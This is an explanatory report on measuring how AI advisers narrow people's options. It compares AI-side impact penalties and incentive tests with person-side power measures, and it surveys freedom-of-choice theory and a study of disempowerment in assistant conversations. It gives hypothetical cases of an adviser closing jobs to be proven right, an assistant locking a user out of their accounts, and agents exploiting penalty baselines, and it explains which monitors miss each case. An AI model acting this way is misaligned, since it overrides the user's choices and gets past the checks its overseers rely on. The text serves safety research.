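Respect also leaves open how finely to divide the goals. Adding desks to the list of goals can hide the loss of two jobs, much as adding 97 harmless states made Dreamland look attractive. Someone still has to judge which choices matter to the person, and it would be odd not to ask them.

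## Whether the AI's own power can stand in for a measure of the person's

The developer of an AI adviser with millions of users can't easily ask each user which choices matter. But the developer can estimate what the AI could achieve in a given situation without knowing what any user wants. If some measure of the AI's own power changed reliably whenever the AI narrowed a person's options, the developer could monitor that measure instead of modeling the person.

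The AI's POWER does not work as a measure of the person's power, since closing jobs never raised the AI's POWER in the main example. Safety researchers have also designed impact penalties, which lower an AI's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires. Two well-known ones depend on what the AI itself can still do.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will sometimes give an AI the wrong reward function and correct it later. By then the AI may have broken something it needed to achieve the right goal. The paper proposes attainable utility preservation, which makes the AI keep its ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that it will also stay able to pursue the right one.

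The designers first pick a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the AI learns Q_i(s, a), the most reward it could collect under that goal if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. It compares this with the value of doing nothing for one step, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Dividing by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) removes the units of reward. The AI then receives its ordinary reward minus λ times the quotient, where the designers choose the weight λ.

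The penalty applies equally to gains and losses in what an AI can attain. Disabling an off-switch is a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the AI from doing it.

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* are some evidence for monitoring the AI's power instead of the person's. Turner and colleagues used five small gridworlds to test an agent that was penalized for changing its own ability to achieve random auxiliary goals. In one gridworld, a person paced across the agent's route. An ordinary learning agent walked into the person, while the penalized agent avoided them, although the penalty didn't refer to people. In another, the agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, and a penalty based on five random goals was enough to prevent this. The likely reason is that many goals depend on the same environment, so whatever ruins it for some goals tends to ruin it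 for others.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from R(x; y), the AI's best chance of getting from state x to state y, with an optional discount for slow routes. Their penalty is

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Here s is the present state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have come about if the AI had done nothing. For each y, the formula counts any drop in reachability and treats a gain as zero. The AI therefore gets a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Older penalties lacked this property because they depended only on whether the AI could still get back to the baseline.

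### The penalties on the jobs

To apply both penalties to the adviser, give it one auxiliary goal per job, worth 1 if the person ends up there. As before, the adviser has one chance to close jobs and can afterwards only recommend. Leaving all three open counts as doing nothing. (The figures in the rest of this section that concern jobs are arithmetic on the invented example, without discounting.)

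If the person never listens, the adviser can attain each goal with probability 1/3. After the adviser closes B and C, the probability is 1 for the remaining job and 0 for the other two. The absolute changes are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 0.44. If only losses count, as in relative reachability, the average over the three jobs is 0.22.

So some AI-side measures change when a person's options narrow, even where POWER stays the same. The average attainable value is 1/3 both before and after, because the gain on A cancels the losses on B and C. POWER averages over goals before the two situations are compared, so it misses these changes. The penalties compare the situations for each goal and then average the results. They also detect the narrowing with random auxiliary goals. If rewards for the three jobs are drawn uniformly at random, the average absolute change is 0.19.

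The penalty can register the closure without preventing it. Recommending A also incurs a penalty, because it makes B and C less attainable with anyone who might comply. At a compliance rate of 0.4, the penalty after dividing by the scale is 0.44λ for recommending A with all jobs open and 0.89λ for closing B and C first, after which the recommendation adds no further penalty. Closing them raises the match rate by 0.4, so the adviser still scores higher by doing so unless λ is above 0.9.

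In general, the weight λ has to exceed (1 + 2ε)/2 to stop this adviser. The default weight in *Conservative Agency* was 0.67, which would be enough only if the compliance rate ε were below about 0.17. With λ above 1, the agents in that paper's gridworlds never finished their task.

### An AI that can do everything itself

Suppose an assistant runs the person's job search and has full access to their accounts. It can put the person in any of the three jobs, regardless of which they would choose, but so far it has let them choose. It then changes the password and doesn't tell them the new one.

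The assistant can still attain every goal with certainty, so its attainable values stay at 1, 1 and 1, its POWER stays at 3/4, and both penalties are 0. But the person had three jobs to choose from and now has none. If the assistant then puts everyone in A, the person's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls from 1.585 bits to 0.

Changing λ doesn't help, because every difference in the formula is zero. Adding an auxiliary goal about who holds the password would help little, because the assistant can hand the password back at any time, so that goal also stays attainable, apart from a short delay. The person can't make the assistant return the password, so the loss may be permanent for them even though the assistant could reverse it.

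Yang and colleagues make the general point that a state can remain accessible while other parties entirely control access to it, so an assistant can remove the influence of a person's actions without changing a reachability measure. In their illustration, a bystander's different actions lead to different futures under a reference assistant but to the same future under the trained one. They use this argument against both penalties, but their main experiments measured empowerment and reward, not the penalties.

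Monitoring the AI's own power can sometimes detect when an assistant acquires control. If an adviser that could only make recommendations gains the ability to place an independent person in any job, its attainable values rise from 1/3 to 1, an average change of 0.67. Relative reachability would still give 0 because it ignores gains. And if the person hands over the accounts on the first day, there is no acquisition to penalise.

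In his thesis, Turner describes the penalty's aim as producing an agent that keeps its ability to optimise the correct goal once people supply it. An assistant could meet that aim even after taking over every decision in someone's life, if it would still accept a new objective from its developer.

### Loopholes in the baseline

Both penalties compare the world with how it would otherwise have been, and each way of choosing that baseline has known faults.

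One option is to use the starting state as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. Under either penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating it would be an irreversible change. In the jobs example, a person who accepts A gives up B and C. An adviser could keep its penalty low by stopping them from accepting any job, so the penalty would give it a reason to control them.

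Comparing with a world in which the AI never acted avoids this problem but rewards the AI for undoing good work. In one example, an agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. The agent then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli therefore compare each action with doing nothing for just that step.

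The stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. In one example, an AI that disables an off-switch one step before the deadline for doing so incurs a penalty of 1, because it could have waited and disabled the switch at the next step. If its choice were compared with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the example's discount rate of γ = 0.996. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice lets the comparison capture the delayed effect.

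Omissions are a harder problem. The adviser at the start of this report closed off jobs by letting deadlines pass. If doing nothing is the baseline, letting a deadline pass has a penalty of 0 by construction, while submitting the application incurs a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The AI then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

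A measure of the person's power would have the same fault if it used the same baseline. The index in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* avoids this by comparing the person's position with what they could have attained alone at the start.

A single total of a person's options can hide the loss of one option when another replaces it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi with a vase and leave empowerment unchanged. Likewise, if an adviser closes C and opens a fourth job, D, an independent person still has 1.585 bits, although someone who wanted C has lost it. The penalties do better here because comparing goal by goal would reveal the swap, whether the goals are the AI's or the person's.

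### Penalties computed for other agents

A goal-by-goal comparison can use the person's abilities instead of the AI's. Heitzig and Potham call their capability measure a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, and the main change is that they compute it for the person.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already moved the calculation to other agents. They object that earlier penalties consider only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities. In their basic version, one agent acts alone and others act after it finishes. When it finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

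γ × α₂ × Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function that some later agent might have, and P(V) is its probability. The coefficient α₁ multiplies the agent's own reward, and the "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much others count. Another version caps each V(s′) at its value in the starting state, so the agent loses reward by harming others but gains none by helping them.

They also tested a version in which two agents act at the same time and both need the only key to a factory. An agent that gives no weight to the other leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. A weight of just over 0.011 is enough to make it return the key, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90.

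In the jobs example, suppose the person is equally likely to want each job. If the adviser recommends A and leaves all three open, the person gets the job they want with probability 1 − 2ε/3. If the adviser closes B and C, the probability is 1/3. The person's loss, 2(1 − ε)/3, equals the adviser's gain in match rate, so at any compliance rate below 1, the adviser leaves the jobs open whenever it gives the person more weight than itself. The locked account also counts, since the person's chance of getting the job they want falls from 1 to 1/3 when the assistant puts everyone in A.

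A drawback is that someone has to supply the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution of them, and note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Their agent may also avoid finishing its task so that the final evaluation never happens.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) has the AI estimate another agent's value by imagining itself in that agent's place. This works only if the two have similar goals. An AI adviser whose goal is to make correct recommendations might conclude that the person shares that goal, and would then treat closing off jobs to them as harmless.

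*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation, an AI-side penalty, to arbitrary scoring functions, so a developer could presumably use one that estimates what the person can still attain. The method also adjusts λ during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That guarantee would cover narrowing of the person's options only if the developer counted it as a bad outcome.

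### Testing for an incentive to control

A developer could also look at the AI's incentives instead of its abilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which show an AI's decision, its reward and the variables between them, with arrows for causal effects. An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is a means to reward. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if X alone responded as if the AI had made a different decision.

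In the adviser's diagram, arrows run from its decision to the set of open jobs, from that set to the job the person takes, and from that job to the reward. An optimal adviser closes B and C and recommends A. If B and C had stayed open while it still recommended A, its match rate would have been lower at any compliance rate below 1, so it has an incentive to control which jobs are open.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, but without one there can be no incentive, whatever the numbers are. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the condition for recommender systems as having both the ability to influence the variable and a motive to do so.

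This test can detect the locked account. If the person might otherwise take a different job before the assistant acts, locking them out raises the assistant's reward for a correct recommendation, even though its abilities stay the same.

But the test leaves out side effects, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It tests for motives, so it misses harm that serves no purpose for the AI. Suppose an assistant earns reward only for fast replies and speeds itself up by dropping its connections to employers B and C. The jobs open to the person don't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to control them, yet the person has lost two job options. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same kind of path marks what an agent can intend.

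The diagrams can also help developers redesign a system. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender system that could earn more clicks by making users' opinions more extreme. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. A developer could likewise reward the adviser for naming the job that a model predicts the person would take if all three were open. The adviser would then gain nothing by closing jobs.

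*Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that this depends on where the model came from. If developers trained it on past users already influenced by recommendations, its predictions include that influence, and the system may still adapt to how people respond to it. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and proposed training the model on posts that users see one at a time.

Their diagrams say nothing about how strong an incentive is, and someone has to know the causal structure in advance.

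### The experiment that would decide it

The dispute is partly empirical. Researchers could score the same AI actions with both kinds of measure, then count the harmful actions each one misses and the harmless ones it flags. A small example with seven hand-picked actions shows how the count works. The penalties are averages per job, before dividing by the scale, and the person's power is Heitzig and Potham's measure with an adviser that always recommends A.

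| What the AI does | Change in POWER | Attainable utility penalty | Relative reachability penalty | Change in person's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes two jobs, ε = 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | −1.58 |
| Closes two jobs, ε = 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.78 |
| Closes two jobs, ε = 1 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Locks the person out | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |
| Raises ε from 0 to 0.4 | +0.10 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.80 |
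| Lowers ε from 0.4 to 0 | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | +0.80 |
| Finds a fourth job, ε = 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 | +0.42 |

Each of the top five actions reduces the person's options or influence. A monitor that checked only for gains in POWER would miss four of them. Relative reachability misses two, and attainable utility preservation misses only the locked account. The person-side measure also misses one, closing jobs to an obedient person, which both penalties register strongly. A developer who used both attainable utility preservation and the person-side measure would catch all five.

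The bottom two actions help the person, but both penalties wrongly flag them. Helping someone think for themselves makes them harder to steer, which reduces what the adviser can attain. Relative reachability even penalises the adviser for reducing the person's reliance but not for increasing it.

Attainable utility preservation gives 0.27 for both the rise and the fall, so no threshold on that figure could separate them. Dividing by the scale separates these two cases, giving 0.80 for the rise and 0.44 for the fall, but it doesn't separate rises from falls in general. A fall in compliance from 0.8 to 0 scores 0.62, which is higher than the 0.29 for a rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

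Seven chosen cases can't show how often such errors would occur in practice, and nobody appears to have published the full comparison in 2025 or 2026. Harris and Suo found a correlation of −0.5 between the two parties' POWER, but across positions on a grid, not across actions. The closest recent study, by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, compares measures of the person's power with one another.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. They ranked the states by empowerment, by goal revelation, and by a lower bound on goal revelation derived from the person's capabilities. The average rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. The same state ranked highest by both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments,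 and by both goal revelation and its lower bound in 41.8%.

These environments made it easier for measures of the person's power to agree, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing disrupted the person's choices. Since those measures still diverged this much, a measure of the AI's power is unlikely to match all of them.

The same method would suit the full experiment if the environments included an AI with its own actions. Yang and colleagues' randomly generated layouts would also work, and researchers could compute both penalties in them for every move the assistant makes.

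The experiment needs a standard of harm that is independent of both measures. If a harmful action were defined as one that lowers the person's measured power, the person-side measure would identify harm correctly by definition. One solution is to give people a goal only after the AI has acted and record whether they reach it, with and without the AI's action.

Researchers should also vary how accurately the person is modeled and how much the AI can do without the person. A measure of the person's power that wrongly assumes the person always follows the adviser will miss the closing of any job the adviser doesn't recommend. The locked account example suggests that measures of the AI's power will miss more of the person's losses as AIs become more capable, because an AI that can bring about every outcome itself loses no power when the person can't.

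## Whether fewer options always means less power for the person

Closing jobs reduces the power of anyone who doesn't already obey the adviser, by every measure so far except guaranteed value. Welfare economists have argued since the 1980s about whether such measures are right. They ask which of two option sets gives a person more freedom of choice, and the best-known formal answer is that only the number of options matters.

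### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived that answer from three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change how they rank.

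The jobs show why these axioms rank sets only by size. Indifference means that having only A gives as much freedom as having only B. Independence means that adding C to both keeps them equal, so {A, C} gives as much freedom as {B, C}. Repeating this step for every pair makes all sets of equal size equal in freedom. Strict monotonicity means that {A, B} gives more freedom than {A}, and adding C to both shows that all three jobs give more freedom than {A, C}. So a larger set always gives more freedom than a smaller one.

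POWER with independent uniform rewards, which is k/(k + 1) for k lasting outcomes, ranks option sets in the same order, and so does the logarithmic count. A measure by the economist Kenneth Arrow, described in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), helps explain why. It averages the value of a person's best option over the preferences they might turn out to have, and it can reduce to counting if every preference ordering is equally likely.

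Foster also loosened the axioms to find out which of them the result depends on. If an extra option can leave freedom unchanged but never reduce it, two rankings satisfy the axioms, counting and a trivial one that treats all sets as equal. If independence also covers only adding options, not removing them, one can count up to some ceiling and ignore everything beyond it. With a ceiling of three, someone who can choose among 100 jobs is no freer than someone who can choose among three. Every version keeps indifference between no-choice situations, which Foster identifies as the key axiom. He reads the theorem as describing what anyone can say about freedom knowing only that the options differ.

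A developer who knows nothing about what users want is in roughly that position. But Pattanaik and Xu called counting options "naive", and van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. Since the three axioms lead to such a crude rule, at least one of the axioms should be rejected.

### Near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu themselves suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. By their axioms, a person who can only take the train is as free as one who can only take a blue car. If each can now also take a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free. Yet a train and a car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ in colour. The earlier example, in which three desks in job A hid the loss of two jobs, relies on the same weakness.

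An obvious fix is to count groups of similar options, as Pattanaik and Xu later proposed. Van Hees objects that this treats similarity as all or nothing, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, instead judges freedom by the range that the options span. Van Hees finds it odd that, under this rule, a country that permits only the most extreme political opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between.

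Van Hees tried giving each new option more weight the further it is from those already available, but found that several natural ways of doing this lead to contradictions. With holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, for example, the distance from a holiday to a set could be the difference in length between that holiday and the closest one in the set.

A person whose only option is a one-week holiday has as much freedom as a person whose only option is a four-week holiday. If we add a three-week holiday to both sets of options, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. Adding a two-week holiday to both sets doesn't change the ranking, because it is one week from the nearest option in each, so {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning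 ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}.

So distance alone, at least when measured like this, can't tell a developer how much less a desk should count than a job.

### Options nobody would want

The economist Amartya Sen objected to indifference between no-choice situations, the principle that people with only one option are equally free. In an example quoted in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, one person may only walk home and another may only hop home on one leg. Sen thinks it absurd to call them equally free, because hardly anyone would choose to hop. He concludes that we can't separate effective freedom from preferences. For the same reason, letting the first person hop as well adds little to their freedom.

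Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already proposed measuring a person's freedom by the preferences a reasonable person in their position might have, rather than by the person's own preferences. They call an option significant if at least one such preference ranks it strictly above every other option in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and has no effect otherwise. This resembles the power-seeking theorems, where an option that isn't uniquely best for any goal gains the agent nothing.

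Jones and Sugden then proved that these two principles conflict with indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. {hop} and {walk} offer equal freedom because neither gives the person a choice. Adding hopping to walking doesn't change freedom, so {walk} and {walk, hop} also offer equal freedom. {walk, hop} would therefore have to offer more freedom than itself, which is impossible.

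POWER avoids the contradiction because it need not satisfy indifference. If the reward distribution always gives walking a higher reward than the alternative, a person who can only walk has more POWER than one who has only the alternative. With independent uniform rewards, no option is better than another for every goal, so the conflict does not arise.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only essential options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they pool them and rank higher the set that contributes more essential options to the pool. If every option is essential, this just means counting options. Otherwise the rule can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the presence of one excellent job makes three dull jobs inessential but leaves two specialist jobs essential. The three dull jobs then beat the two specialist jobs by three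 to two, the specialist jobs beat the excellent job by two to one, and the excellent job beats the dull jobs by one to zero.

Preferences can also be a reason to care about options that a person turns down. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. If the food disappears, the person who was fasting still eats nothing but can no longer fast. Sen suggests treating "choosing A when B and C were available" as a different achievement from "taking A". On that view, removing B and C is a loss even for a person who would have taken A anyway.

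However these disputes are settled, the adviser in the standard example leaves the person with less power. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that if each option has some positive weight, and we add up the weights instead of counting options, the only comparisons that hold for every choice of weights are those where one set contains the other. Swapping job C for job D could therefore be a gain or a loss, but closing B and C without adding anything, as the adviser does, is a loss whatever the weights.

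### How large the loss is

Measures that agree on the order of option sets can disagree widely about the gaps between them. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed another scale, the share of a fixed list of actions that a person is free to perform. The table compares it with POWER under uniform rewards and with the logarithmic count. (These and the other calculations in this section are arithmetic on invented cases.)

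| Options before and after | POWER lost | Bits lost | Share of the list lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 to 3 | 0.240 | 5.06 | 0.97 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.250 | 1.58 | 0.67 |

Halving 100 options lowers POWER only from 0.990 to 0.980, but it removes one bit, the same as going from two options to one. Closing 97 jobs out of 100 even lowers POWER slightly less than closing two out of three. A developer who investigated only drops of more than 0.1 in the person's POWER would miss the cut from 100 options to 50.

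The figure is small because the rewards are uniformly distributed. The best of 50 random draws is nearly as good as the best of 100, so a person who would be happy with any of several jobs loses little. Suppose instead that the person has a vocation, which they value at 1, and values every other job at 0. If the vocation is equally likely to be any of the 100 jobs, closing half of them halves the person's POWER, from 1 to 0.5. Anyone choosing a scale therefore has to judge first how replaceable the options are.

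### Narrowing that a person may welcome

Counting options measures freedom only under assumptions that don't always hold. Foster notes that a larger set gives a better opportunity only if the added options have positive value and don't make deciding too burdensome. He also cites Walter Bossert's point that Pattanaik and Xu assume people control their choices completely and can't end up with a bad option by accident. Foster observes that if a mortal enemy picked from your menu, every extra item could only hurt you. For the same reason, closing some options counted as a gain under guaranteed value, which assumes the worst possible adviser.

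The simplest case is removing a dangerous option. Suppose the three jobs appear beside a fraudulent advert. The job the person wants is worth 1 to them, and they would lose 10 if they fell for the advert. If they fall for it 5% of the time and otherwise take the job they want, their expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Hiding the advert raises this to 1, although the number of options falls from four to three.

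Jones and Sugden's test helps to distinguish hiding the advert from controlling the person. No reasonable person who understood the advert would pick it, so hiding it takes away nothing significant. Deep-sea welding is dangerous too, but some reasonable people want to do it. An adviser that hides welding jobs from everyone decides for them how much risk to take, when it could warn them instead. The test also requires someone other than the adviser to say what a reasonable person might want, because an adviser with a stake in job A could judge jobs B and C unreasonable.

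A short list can help someone who doesn't have time to consider every option. Suppose there are 100 jobs, whose values to the person are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the person has time to look at five. If they pick five at random, the best is worth 5/6, or 0.83, on average. If an adviser that knows their tastes shows them their top five, the best is worth 0.99 on average. If the adviser shows them the five that suit them least, the best is worth 0.05 on average. The person sees five jobs in all three cases, so the number of options alone doesn't show whether the adviser helped or harmed them.

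A short list should follow the person's criteria and keep the full list within reach if it is not to count as control. If one click brings back the other 95 jobs, the person loses almost no POWER, because POWER differs little between states that can reach each other in one step. But this assumes the person knows the button exists and would press it if the list were poor. A measure based on how people actually behave would show a larger loss if nobody ever pressed it.

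Commitments are harder to judge because they have to hold even when the person wants to reverse them. A person who asks the adviser to close off two jobs to stop dithering ends up with the same single option as in the example of control, but in this case they asked for it. Their consent should cover the specific options being closed off, and they should have understood what they were agreeing to.

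Economists usually value flexibility because people are unsure what they will want later, and a commitment gives up that flexibility. A commitment the person can undo at once is useless, but one they can never undo holds them to a judgement based on what they knew when they made it. A notice period, like the 24 hours for the keys to the alcohol cupboard, is a reasonable compromise as long as the person, not the adviser, sets the terms.

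Giving up options now can give a person more options later. Suppose a person gives up all three jobs to take a year's training, after which six jobs are open to them. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, with one step per month and a discount factor γ of 0.99, each of the six is discounted to 0.99¹² = 0.89. The person's power rises from 1.58 bits to log₂ (6 × 0.89²), or 2.24. With γ at 0.9 it falls to −1.06. The training is therefore a gain for a patient person and a heavy loss for an impatient one, and an adviser that chose γ could justify closing almost any option by promising more later. At the least, γ should be the person's own, and somebody should check that the six jobs really do open.

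In all these cases, the narrowing is acceptable because of something outside the option set. *Ranking Sets of Objects* makes a similar point about causes. Two people may both be unable to become footballers, one because of a physical disability and the other because the state bars Black players. Arguably the second has lost more freedom, but a ranking that takes option sets as given can't reflect this. Likewise, a developer can't tell from a record of which jobs closed whether the person asked to have them ruled out, whether a deadline passed by chance, or whether the adviser wanted to be right.

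### Influence that closes nothing

Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who becomes a teacher although she would rather be a civil engineer. Her society might have removed engineering from her options, a local chieftain might have pressed her to adopt his preferences, or an official might have chosen for her. An adviser that removes jobs from a person's options acts like the society in this example, but one that changes what people believe or want can leave every option open.

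Suppose the adviser falsely tells an independent person that job B is no longer available. The person could still apply, so their empowerment stays at 1.58 bits. Their power on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls to 1 bit, because that measure uses predictions of how people will behave, and someone who wants B will no longer try for it.

If the adviser instead persuades everyone to want A, neither figure changes, because a person who did want B or C would still get it. Dahl's measure of power over someone does rise, because the chance that the person takes A goes from 1/3 to 1. But it would also rise if the adviser had only told the person something true about A. To tell manipulation from good advice, we have to judge which beliefs are accurate and which wants are the person's own.

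### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), takes such a view. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. In its main illustration, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them to rank jobs above nature, or write them a public comment that misstates their position.

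The definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. The person with the misleading comment counts as disempowered even though they could have written their own. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS has lost a capacity but isn't disempowered in this sense. Deferring to an AI doesn't count either, unless it leads the person to hold false beliefs, adopt borrowed values or act in ways that don't fit their own values.

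Sharma and colleagues collected 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept almost 90% of the conversations that it should have kept. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, a measure that counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe".

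A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the ratings mostly concern potential harm, based on whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs or whether the user handed over value judgements or actions. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
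|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

(The last column also includes cases with only moderate potential, so it is not a share of the middle one.)

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The rates also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, against under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. When users' beliefs became distorted, it was usually because the assistant agreed too readily with what they already suspected. It rarely made things up. In the cases of distorted action, people sent messages the assistant had drafted, often to partners or relatives, and some wrote afterwards that "it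 wasn't me".

In a separate set of feedback from Claude.ai, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. This fits Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. The support is limited, because the feedback comes only from users who chose to give it and doesn't follow individual users as their reliance grows.

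### What the conversations say about options

Situational disempowerment and the loss of options can each occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation, if they understand it and act on their own values. Suppose the adviser openly lets two deadlines pass. The person knows that only A is left, still wishes it were B, and takes A as the best available. They have lost 1.58 bits of power, yet their beliefs are accurate and their values are their own. The definition does cover actions that an AI takes on someone's behalf, so withdrawing an application without asking might count, but it is less clear whether letting a deadline pass does. When the adviser instead persuades everyone to want A, the person loses no bits, but if the new want isn't authentically theirs, this is a clear example of situational disempowerment.

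A low rate in this study is therefore no evidence that assistants rarely narrow people's options. The classifiers didn't look for that, and a chat transcript seldom shows which options the user had before and after. Some users who adopted false beliefs did report ending relationships or moving home, which can close off options for years. In those cases the assistant changed what the person believed, and the person then gave up the options. But the researchers had only single conversations and did not observe users' circumstances afterwards, so they couldn't tell which options stayed closed. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so asking people whether they feel worse off would miss many cases.

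*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants on six behaviours that bear on human agency, including avoiding value manipulation. Language models wrote and checked the simulated user queries and graded the assistants' replies. Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied a good deal between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a single average would have hidden. Models that were more capable, or trained harder to follow instructions, were not consistently better.

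The queries are simulated, so no real person's options change in this test either. It can show that an assistant tends to push its own values on a user who asks about three jobs, but not whether a real user would give in or which jobs would still be open a month later. To find this out, researchers would have to follow volunteers, record which jobs they could get before and after taking advice, and compare them with similar people who had no adviser.
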